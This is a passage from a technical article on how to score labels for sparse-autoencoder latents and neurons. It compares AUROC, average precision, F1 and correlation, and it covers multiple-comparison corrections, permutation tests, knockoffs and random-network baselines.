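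- The missing-labels test removes each positive mark from the correct label with a probability of one half.
- The extra-labels test adds positive marks to random other inputs until the label covers about twice as many.

All metrics were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A metric passed if the altered label scored more than 0.001 lower than the original for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones.

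The real units came from eight settings. Four used hidden or output neurons of image classifiers, two used detectors of bird attributes such as wing colour, and two used the GPT-2 output neurons that predict common tokens. The simulated units matched their labels perfectly and fired on 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. The experiments didn't include SAE latents, but the simulated results depend only on how often a unit fires, so they should apply to SAE latents too.

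Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of the unit's activation, so their metric names differ from the usual ones. Their "AUC" takes the activation, cut off at a threshold, as the truth and the label as the score. The usual AUROC for a latent takes the label as the truth and the activation as the score, and they define this in the appendix as "inverse AUC". Likewise, the usual average precision is their "inverse AUPRC". They also swap the usual meanings of precision and recall.

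The last column in the table comes from a separate comparison on neurons whose function is known.

| Metric | Name in the paper | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, label as truth | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| AUROC, activation as truth | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Average precision, label as truth | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
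| Average precision, activation as truth | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Difference in means | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |

The usual AUROC failed the missing-labels test, and the reversed version failed the extra-labels test. Five metrics passed every test: correlation, F1, average precision with the activation as truth, intersection over union (which always ranks labels in the same order as F1), and cosine similarity. However, cosine similarity's performance collapsed after a constant was added to every activation.

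The team classed the usual average precision as borderline. It passed on real units but failed one simulated case, in which the correct label covered half the data and the broad label covered nearly all of it. Any latent gets an average precision close to 1 for a label that covers almost all the data.

AUROC failed more often when labels were rare, as the formula predicts. It passed the missing-labels test on 21% of the output neurons in one ImageNet classifier, where most labels cover 0.1% of the images. On the bird attributes, each present in at least 5% of images, it passed every time. Deleting labels at random did not cause the failures. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced broad categories with real subcategories, AUROC passed only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random subsets of the same categories.

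The 52.8% depends on the cutoff of 0.001. Lowering the cutoff to 0.0001 raised AUROC's pass rate on the ImageNet output neurons from 21% to 78%. So AUROC usually moves in the right direction, but often by a tiny amount. For a rare enough label, the drop in AUROC would be below any fixed cutoff.

Such small drops are hard to use because a rare domain also makes the AUROC itself uncertain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a limit on the sampling error. With n independent inputs, of which a share ρ belongs to the domain, the measured AUROC is within

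$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this is 0.03 if half the inputs are in the domain and 0.14 if 1% are. The typical error is smaller, since the formula covers the worst case, but 0.0025 is still a very small difference to rely on. A precise metric isn't necessarily a useful one, though. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, plain accuracy settled down fastest, but it had failed both of the label tests. If a latent and a label are both rare, they agree on nearly every input whether or not they are related.

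Oikarinen and colleagues paired every known neuron with every candidate label and measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct pairs first. A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Correlation did best on average across ten settings. This is weaker evidence about whether a metric can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad, because most of the wrong pairs matched a neuron with a completely unrelated label. Most of the neurons were also output neurons trained to match the labels, so hidden units may behave differently.

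### Generated images

AUROC's weakness with narrow labels is more serious when a researcher generates the test images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuron's label to a text-to-image model, which produces about 50 pictures, and scores the label by how often the neuron is more active on a generated picture than on a control photograph. Ties get no credit. This works for any label the image model can draw, so nobody has to find and mark real examples.

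The method easily distinguishes a correct label from an unrelated one. On output neurons from four image classifiers, the true class name averaged an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen classes averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. But this check doesn't include labels that are slightly too narrow.

Suppose a neuron fires equally on all dogs, and 10% of the control photographs contain a dog. The label "dog" gets an AUROC of 0.90, because the generated dogs only tie with the dogs among the controls. The label "poodle" also gets 0.90, because every generated poodle activates the neuron and the controls are the same. The label "animal" gets 0.45 if half of the generated animals are dogs. AUROC can therefore distinguish the right label from the broad one, but not from the narrow one.

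Oikarinen and colleagues note that this tolerance is partly useful, since a metric that fell sharply when the controls included unmarked dogs would give the correct label too low a score. They suggest having a model mark the concept in all the images, or combining the generated images with a test on real ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) takes a similar approach, reporting both the AUROC of generated against random images and the correlation between the neuron's activations and a model's estimates of how well real images fit the label.

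Kopf and colleagues also used their method to compare ways of labelling neurons. INVERT, which chooses the label with the highest AUROC, had the best AUROC on most of the six models. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that using the same metric to choose and evaluate labels may have favoured INVERT. On their other metric, which compares mean activations, the rival method CLIP-Dissect did better on five of the six.

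### What the alternatives miss

Average precision handles the narrow label well because it takes account of how often the latent fires. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both metrics in a similar form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right]$$

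Here t is the activation of a random domain input, FPR(t) is the share of out-of-domain inputs whose activation s is higher than t, P(s > t) is the same share among all inputs, and P(y = 0) is the share of all inputs that are outside the domain. The formulas assume no ties, but the narrow label still shows the effect if we count tied inputs as higher. About 0.5% of the inputs outside the label activate the latent, which hardly lowers the AUROC. Average precision divides that 0.5% by the 1% of all inputs that activate the latent, so it falls by about 0.5.

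However, average precision has no fixed baseline. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of inputs in the domain, according to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis. In the guide's simulated example, the AUROC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32. That 0.32 would be poor if half of the inputs were in the domain, but good if only 1% were.

F1 also depends on how common the domain is, and it requires a threshold. A poor threshold can spoil it: on the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 passed the missing-labels test only 57% of the time, while correlation passed 99% of the time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, adjusted F1 for both problems when they matched SAE latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They scored each post by the share of its tokens that activated the latent, tried 19 thresholds, and kept the highest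 value of

$$F1^{c} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the tag's actual frequency, and π₀ is a frequency the researcher chooses. The calibrated F1 estimates the F1 each tag would have if its frequency were π₀, which makes scores for common and rare tags comparable.

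π₀ affects which wrong labels score well. In the example with 10,000 inputs, setting π₀ to one half gives the narrow label 0.9975 and the broad one 0.67, so the calibrated F1 has the same weakness as AUROC. With a π₀ of 0.001, the narrow label drops to 0.28 and the broad one stays at 0.67. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.001 after checking which values produced labels that worked well for steering the model. They suspect that a low value helps by favouring high thresholds, which exclude posts that mention a topic only in passing and don't have its tag. The score was erratic for tags with few posts, so they required at least 50 posts per tag.

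Correlation needs no threshold and did best in both comparisons by Oikarinen and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) also reports that, for latents in recommendation systems, correlation reflected the match between a latent and an item's attributes better than AUROC did. But correlation depends on the size of the activations. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the 100 inputs in a domain, with a value of 1 on 99 of them and 100 on the other. Its AUROC, average precision and F1 are all 1, but its correlation with the label is only 0.20. A low correlation can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the latent's activations vary widely within the right domain.

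Enrichment among the top activations has the same weakness as AUROC, but worse. It equals the share of the label's inputs that are in the top group, divided by the share of all inputs that are in that group. Any label whose inputs all fall in the top group therefore gets the maximum enrichment, even if it covers only one input in the group. That is why the right label and the narrow one both have an enrichment of 100 in the first table. Reporting enrichment next to AUROC, as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did, doesn't reveal when a label is too narrow.

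### The case for keeping AUROC

AUROC's main advantage is that it doesn't change with the share of inputs in the domain. Take the earlier latent that fires on 90% of medical passages and 1% of others, and measure it on two datasets:

| Metric | 1% of passages are medical | 50% of passages are medical |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Average precision | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
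| Correlation | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Enrichment | 48 | 2.0 |

If a latent behaves identically on two test sets that differ only in the share of inputs from the domain, its AUROC stays the same, but its precision and F1 change. Researchers often build test sets in which half the inputs belong to the domain, so the precision and F1 they report partly reflect that choice. AUROC also needs no threshold, so researchers can't adjust one after seeing the results.

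The results on known neurons give some support to this defence. When every label was one of 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes, the usual average precision scored 0.9999, the best of any metric, and AUROC scored 0.942. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories of various sizes, average precision fell to 0.113, while AUROC fell only to 0.812. One likely reason is that a neuron for a single breed of dog also ranks other dogs above cars and buildings, so it can have a higher average precision for "dog", which is common, than for its own breed, which is rare.

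McDermott and colleagues reject the common advice to prefer average precision whenever the domain is rare. They prove that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring inputs raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises average precision more if the pair is near the top. The choice between the two should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. They also show that average precision can favour groups in which positives are common. A researcher who used it to choose a medical latent, testing on a mixture of science news and general web text, might get one that works well mainly on the science news, where medical text is more common.

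Their argument is about comparing classifiers on one fixed label. It applies to a search for the best "cardiology" latent, where someone who must not miss a case might reasonably prefer latent B, despite its 50 false alarms, to latent A. It doesn't help much in choosing between "cardiology" and "medicine" as names for one latent, because the label is no longer fixed.

AUROC can detect a label that is too narrow if the negatives include enough inputs outside the label that activate the latent. If the researcher compares the narrow label's 50 inputs with 100 near misses, half of which activate the latent, the AUROC is 0.75 instead of 0.9975. Someone testing "cardiology" should therefore include other medical text as a separate contrast class. This works only if the researcher can guess what else the latent might respond to.

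### Matching the metric to the claim

AUROC suits the claim that a latent ranks domain inputs above a stated set of other inputs, especially if the researcher wants to compare the result across datasets. It doesn't support the claim that the latent is a good detector in ordinary use. That requires precision and sensitivity at a stated threshold, for a realistic frequency of the domain. If the test set has an artificial balance, the researcher can still estimate the precision from the sensitivity r, the false positive rate q and the expected frequency π:

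$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}$$

Showing that "medicine" is a better name than "cardiology" or "science" requires comparing all three labels on the same inputs. Correlation is the best-supported metric for this, with F1 as a check in case a few extreme activations distort the correlation. Another option is to calculate AUROC in both directions. In the first example, the narrow label scores 0.9975 in the usual direction but 0.75 with the activation as truth, and the broad label shows nearly the reverse. The harmonic mean of the two directions is about 0.86 for each wrong label and 1 for the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this combination passed all their simulated tests but fell just short of 90% on one of their two sets of real neurons.

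When a latent covers only part of a domain, high precision still supports a more modest claim, for example that it fires only on medical text, even if its AUROC and F1 are low. The researcher can then test narrower labels, such as "cardiology", against the same activations.

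## How searching thousands of latents inflates the best score

Even with a suitable metric, the highest score may be partly due to chance. A researcher looking for a "medical" latent usually computes an AUROC for every latent in the SAE and reports the highest. If no latent were related to medicine, the highest of thousands of scores would still be well above 0.5.

### How high chance scores go

Suppose a latent is unrelated to the domain and its activations have no ties. With 50 medical and 50 other passages, its AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058 by the standard-error formula given earlier, so it will rarely score above 0.62. But the best of 16,384 independent latents like this will score about 0.73, roughly four standard deviations above average. The table gives the typical best score for several searches in which every latent is unrelated to the domain.

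| Inputs in each group | Standard deviation | Best of 100 | Best of 1,024 | Best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The number of inputs affects the best score more than the size of the SAE does. Doubling the SAE to 32,768 latents would add only about 0.01 to the 0.73, while halving the data to 25 passages in each group would raise it above 0.80.

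Latents that do respond to the domain can get inflated scores too. Suppose 20 latents all have a true AUROC of 0.70. With 50 passages in each group, the best of them will typically score about 0.80. The top scorer is usually a latent that scored above its true AUROC by chance on these passages, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Ties reduce the inflation. Suppose each latent fires on a random 10 of the 100 passages and is zero on the rest. The standard deviation of the AUROC drops to 0.030, and the highest possible score is 0.60, which requires all ten passages to be medical. The chance of that is about 0.06%, so roughly ten of the 16,384 latents will reach that score. Anyone browsing the passages that activate these latents would find only medical texts, even though their AUROCs are modest.

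Correlation between latents also reduces the inflation, because correlated latents give fewer independent chances of a high score. If the 16,384 latents were 1,024 sets of 16 identical latents, the best score would be about 0.69 instead of 0.73.

### Scoring a latent on the data that chose it

A score is circular if it is computed on the same data used to select the latent. Neuroscientists have argued about this mistake for years and call it "circular analysis" or "double dipping". *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues for the warning against it. A committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping later repeated that warning.

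*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who measure neurons' firing rates before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their initial activity, and the quiet ones seem to fire faster after the manipulation. Some of those neurons were quiet at first only by chance, so their rates would have risen towards the average even without the manipulation.

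The mistake is easy to make without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first. Someone who spends weeks browsing latents and adjusting the medical passages could easily lose track in the same way.

Keeping the latent with the highest AUROC and then reporting that AUROC is circular, but not all selection is. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information* selected brain regions where one kind of recording carried information about what a person was seeing, then related that information to brain-wave power in the same regions. The paper argues that this selection would inflate the result only if the brain waves carried the same information, and it reports moderate evidence that they did not. The principle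 seems right, although moderate evidence is a weak basis for ruling out bias. By the same principle, discarding latents that rarely fire doesn't bias the AUROCs of the rest towards the domain, because the researcher hasn't used the labels.

### What a fresh split repairs

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of inputs and score it on another, because the chance variation that raised its score is specific to the first set. On new inputs, an unrelated latent selected with an AUROC of 0.73 will average 0.5, and a latent with a true AUROC of 0.70 will average 0.70.

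Researchers can also use the first set to settle other choices. *Involuntary motor responses*, a study of how people react to unexpected sounds, used a flawed pilot experiment to choose its time windows and analysis, which were fixed before the researchers looked at data from a second experiment.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best treatment in an experiment, points out that splitting the data widens the confidence interval and leaves less data for finding the true winner. Cross-fitting recovers some precision. The researcher selects a winner on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. But the two halves may select different latents, and the average then measures how well the search works rather than how well either latent scores.

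Selecting again on the fresh data inflates the best score again. If ten latents unrelated to the domain reach a final test with 50 passages in each group, and the researcher reports only the best, it will score about 0.59. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the same point about scanning a model's components, and recommends reporting both the ordinary estimates and intervals corrected for the number of components.

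Searching many latents inflates the best score less when the sample is large. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had about 70,000 simulated events for finding candidates among their 1,024 latents. The best of 1,024 unrelated latents would score about 0.69 with 50 events in each group, but only about 0.52 with 5,000 in each.

### Related inputs on both sides of the split

A split works only if the new inputs are independent of the old ones. Suppose the medical passages come equally from five hospitals, and a latent fires only on one hospital's letterhead. If the researcher divides the passages at random, the latent will score about 0.60 on both halves, and the second score will seem to confirm the first. The latent will score 0.50 if the researcher instead keeps all of each hospital's passages in the same half and the test half doesn't include that hospital.

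The best classifier in *VFUSE*, which combined all the latents at one layer, had an AUROC of 0.877 when the team divided the proteins at random and 0.817 when they kept related proteins together. That drop is uncertain on its own, because scores across the five test groups in the stricter split ranged from 0.72 to 0.98. But the stricter split gave a lower score in 13 of the paper's 14 such comparisons across layers, models and datasets, and the same score in the other.

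Some SAE studies take this precaution. *ESSI* (2026) held out whole images, so that patches of one image never fell on both sides of the split. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resampled whole proteins to get confidence intervals, because positions within a protein are not independent.

Neuroscientists call the underlying error pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the error in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have had it, but gave too little information to tell.

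### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who has too little data to split, or who wants to know how many latents respond to a domain, needs to correct for the number of tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the average number of false positives as m × α for m tests at level α when there is nothing to find. Testing 16,384 latents at 5% would then produce about 819 false positives on average. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* alludes to a 2009 brain-imaging study that used a dead salmon to argue for such corrections.

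The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents and an α of 5%, each latent needs a p-value below 0.000003. That requires an AUROC of about 0.76 with 50 inputs in each group, or about 0.58 with 500. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that this limit holds no matter how the tests depend on each other. But each p-value must be correct, which requires independent inputs.

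Bonferroni is strict, and a researcher compiling a list of candidates may accept a few errors. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m, where q is the target rate and m is the number of tests.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit, and report the first k latents.

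Suppose q is 5% and we test ten latents. Four have p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.035, and the other six have p-values above 0.05. The limits rise in steps of 0.005. The third p-value is below its limit of 0.015 and all larger ones are above theirs, so the procedure reports the first three latents. This includes the second, even though its p-value is above its own limit of 0.010. Bonferroni would report only the first, and an uncorrected 5% test would report four.

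The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a small p-value for one latent doesn't make small p-values for others less likely. SAE latents may violate this assumption because, when the number of active latents is fixed, one can displace another. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any dependence but is much stricter, dividing q by about 10.3 for 16,384 latents.

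*VFUSE* applied Benjamini-Hochberg to 12,288 AUROCs at a time. At the layer with the most discoveries, about 340 latents passed at a 5% false discovery rate, so the expected number of false ones is about 17 if the assumptions held. The top latent scored 0.819. The best of 12,288 unrelated latents would score about 0.64 if the sample was 275 proteins, or 0.60 if it was 275 pairs (the paper's figures don't agree). Searching alone can't explain 0.819, but family resemblance might explain some of it, because the p-values were calculated as if related proteins were independent.

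These corrections only determine which latents to report. They don't lower the AUROCs, so 0.819 is still the highest of many scores, and the paper mentions no separate data for single latents. The whole classifier scored 0.817 on protein families that were not in its training data, so the similar scores don't show that this latent is as good as the classifier.

The correction also has to count every test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that the effective number of tests is much larger than the number reported when the data influence the choice of metric, cutoff or subset. If a researcher searches five layers of 16,384 latents each but corrects only for the tests in the best layer, the correction omits four fifths of the latents searched.

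### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test uses the actual latents to measure how high chance scores go. The researcher computes every latent's AUROC and notes the maximum, then shuffles the domain labels among the inputs, recomputes every AUROC and notes the new maximum. After B shuffles,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled maxima} \ge \text{observed maximum}\}}{B+1}$$

Any latent that scores above 95% of the shuffled maxima is significant at the 5% level, even after correcting for the search. Shuffling doesn't change the activations, so the test preserves ties and correlations between latents and can be less strict than Bonferroni when many latents are near-duplicates. However, dense latents produce most of the maxima because their chance scores vary more, which puts sparse latents at a disadvantage. Using the smallest p-value from each shuffle instead of the largest AUROC reduces this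 disadvantage.

The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that any shuffled arrangement would have been equally likely if the latents were unrelated to the domain. This assumption fails if inputs come in groups that share a label. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, therefore shuffled labels at the level where they were assigned. If all of a participant's recordings had the same label, the study shuffled labels between participants instead of between recordings.

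Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied the maximum test to about 32,000 latents in a small Qwen model. For each latent, they measured the difference in mean activation between answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, and answers to practical requests, such as for recipes. The largest difference was 31.55. The maxima from 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so p was below 0.005.

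The answers came from only 40 prompts, with 100 answers to each, and the shuffle moved individual answers between groups. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so it would have been more appropriate to move all the answers to a prompt together, which would probably have produced higher maximum scores by chance. The gap is wide enough that the result may well hold under that shuffle, but the reported p-value doesn't establish that.

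### Two nulls for neurons in tabular models

Two studies of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, searched for neurons selective for diagnoses in hospital records. Both measured selectivity as one concept's share of a neuron's associations, but they used different null distributions.

Knauer and Rodner derived their null mathematically. They assumed that a neuron's association scores for the C concepts are independent and follow the same distribution. A selectivity of s or more then has a probability of

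$$(1-s)^{C-1}$$

They also ranked the neurons by how strongly each was associated with a concept, and corrected the p-values for testing both measures on every neuron-concept pair. The top pair was significant on two of four prediction tasks, with corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006. On the other two, the p-values were 0.89 and 1.00. They acknowledge that the independence assumption doesn't account for the network's layers or the hierarchy of diagnoses, in which a heart failure label, for instance, implies a circulatory disease label. Only the selectivity measure could reach significance, because the smallest possible p-value for a rank among N neurons is 1/N. With C concepts, the correction multiplies that by 2NC to give 2C, which is always more than 1.

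For ConceptTracer, Knauer and colleagues switched to permutations. They applied the same shuffle to all the concept labels, which preserved the relations between diagnoses, and compared each score with the maximum scores from the shuffled data. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significant. This null is more believable because it assumes only exchangeability, but even that is doubtful if some patients appear more than once. The original training data had 353,150 visits from 182,588 patients. The two studies also used different versions of TabPFN and different association measures, so we can't tell from their results how much the change of null mattered.

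### Does INVERT's p-value allow for its search?

INVERT searches over labels for a fixed neuron, which causes the same problem. Bykov and colleagues chose the label with the highest AUROC from 1,473 concepts and their combinations, then reported an ordinary Mann-Whitney p-value for that label. The p-value would be correct if the label had been chosen in advance, but it doesn't account for the search.

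If a neuron is unrelated to every concept, its score for a single ImageNet class has a standard deviation of 0.041, because each class covers 50 of the 50,000 images. The best of the 1,000 classes would therefore score about 0.63, with a p-value around 0.001. The best label for such a neuron would usually have a p-value below 0.005, as all the INVERT labels did.

Most of the labels shown would still be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,473 concepts, a label covering 50 images needs an AUROC of about 0.67 to be significant. Correcting for 50 billion three-part formulas raises that threshold to about 0.79. The truck and public-transport labels scored between 0.82 and 0.96 and covered more than 50 images, and "Chinese text" scored 0.99.

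High scores for very narrow labels are more doubtful. On a set of labelled scenes, the average best AUROC rose from about 0.90 with single concepts to more than 0.995 with two-part formulas. Some of the gain may be real, but joining two concepts with AND can produce a label that covers only one image. That image has a 0.3% chance of ranking high enough to score at least 0.997, so a search over 1,000 unrelated one-image labels would find such a score about 95% of the time. Requiring each label to cover a minimum number of images helps, and choosing the formula on half the images and testing it on the other half would show whether the gain is real.

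### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate without a p-value for each latent. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for latents related to the sentiment of film reviews. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent, generate a fake version, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents. The labels play no part in this.
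2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs together.
3. Compute W for each latent, which is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and report every latent with W of at least t.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. Because of the 1 in the numerator, at a 10% target the method reports at least ten latents or none, so it can't find the dedicated latents of a domain that has only one or two.

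Enkhbayar examined 512 latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences, and selected 129 at a 10% target. The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximated with a Gaussian. A Gaussian fits SAE latents poorly because they are never negative and often exactly zero. The 512 were the most active of 32,768, so Enkhbayar skipped nearly all the sparse latents that might have had a narrow meaning. The study also covers only one layer and one random seed, and reports accuracy (77.4%) only on the training data.

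A latent can fail the test for lack of data or because another latent carries the same information, so the paper's results don't justify its conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious. The paper also cites a 5.4-fold gap in W between selected and rejected latents, but this comparison is circular because W determined which latents were selected. Splitting off the top quarter would produce about a twofold gap even if W were pure Gaussian noise.

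### Why knockoffs and AUROC can disagree

Knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict the domain given all the other latents, whereas AUROC measures how well the latent separates the domain by itself. Two identical latents that fire on every medical passage and nothing else would each have an AUROC of 1, but knockoffs might select neither, because each adds no information once the other is included.

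Knockoffs can also select a latent that is not selective for the domain. Suppose one latent responds to medical vocabulary and to passage length, a second responds only to length, and medical passages have the same distribution of lengths as the rest. The second latent has an AUROC of 0.5, so it should not be labelled "medical". Knockoffs could still select it, because the model can use it to subtract the effect of length from the first latent.

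Knockoffs therefore suit a researcher who wants a set of latents for predicting a domain, especially a domain that the SAE has split into subfields such as cardiology and oncology. AUROC on fresh data is more relevant for justifying the name of a single latent. Guo and colleagues add that controlling selection errors, with knockoffs or otherwise, does not test the effect of changing a latent.

### Significant but trivial

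None of these corrections filters out differences that are real but tiny. The nearly useless latent described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.52 on 10,000 inputs in each group, would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests.

The researcher should therefore report a confidence interval for the AUROC on fresh data and compare that interval with the smallest AUROC that would justify the label. Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and the latent scores 0.83. With 50 inputs in each group, this score is highly significant against the chance level of 0.5, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.91, so it is inconclusive about whether the latent meets the minimum. With 500 inputs in each group, the score is also highly significant against 0.5, and the interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.86, which just meets the minimum.

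Such intervals are still uncommon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) observe that researchers who search for circuits (the groups of connected components behind a behaviour) seldom report uncertainty. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions their field could still make.

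## What a selective latent must beat: random networks, raw coordinates and trained probes

An AUROC of 0.5 is the right baseline only for the claim that a latent has some association with the domain. Researchers usually want to make stronger claims, each of which needs its own comparison: that the network learned to recognise medicine, that the SAE reveals something the raw activations don't, or that the latent captures most of what the network represents about medicine.

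Suppose a "medical text" latent scores 0.86 on new passages. The scores in this table are invented, but a researcher could measure all of them on the same passages.

| Question | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any association? | Chance | 0.50 |
| Did training create it? | Best latent of an SAE trained on the same network with random weights | 0.78 |
| Did the SAE add anything? | Best single coordinate of the raw activations | 0.84 |
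| How much of the domain does the latent capture? | Probe trained on all the activations | 0.97 |

This latent is clearly associated with medical text. But an untrained network achieves more than three quarters of the latent's margin over chance, and the SAE latent scores only 0.02 higher than a raw coordinate.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the pictures' emotional content, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, calls an explanation a "dead salmon" if an analysis produces it for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

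The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The team ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found principal components that correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). The team deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and doesn't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success, which is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives "awful" and "superb" different activations, so a probe can learn to tell them apart.

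The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. Applied to a "medical" latent, they look like this:

- **Estimation error:** the score depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search.
- **Misspecification:** even the best available explanation fits badly, for example because no single latent covers medicine.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well, such as "medical text" and "formal text" on data where the two always occur together.
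- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures whether activations separate medical text and reports that the network learned to recognise it.

The random BERT result combines the first and the last, and comparison with a random network mainly helps with the latter. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and better statistics on the same data won't solve it.

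The paper proposes testing a finding by running the whole analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights. The p-value has the same form as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Reaching significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

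The team tested probes against 100 random networks in each experiment. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In the third experiment, the team used Pythia-160M, a small model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered that to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

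The other BERT layers do contain information about parts of speech, as the paper points out. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training added to it.

Applying the test to an SAE takes more work because latent 4,211 has no counterpart in a random network. The researcher has to train a new SAE on each random network and search it for its best medical latent. Reusing the old SAE would bias the comparison against the random networks, because its directions fit the trained network's activations.

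### Label scores for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on random networks for *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
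- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control with trained weights, in which fresh random noise replaced the embedding of every token

They sampled 100 latents per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scored them mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Detection scores and several reconstruction measures were also often similar between the two versions. A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

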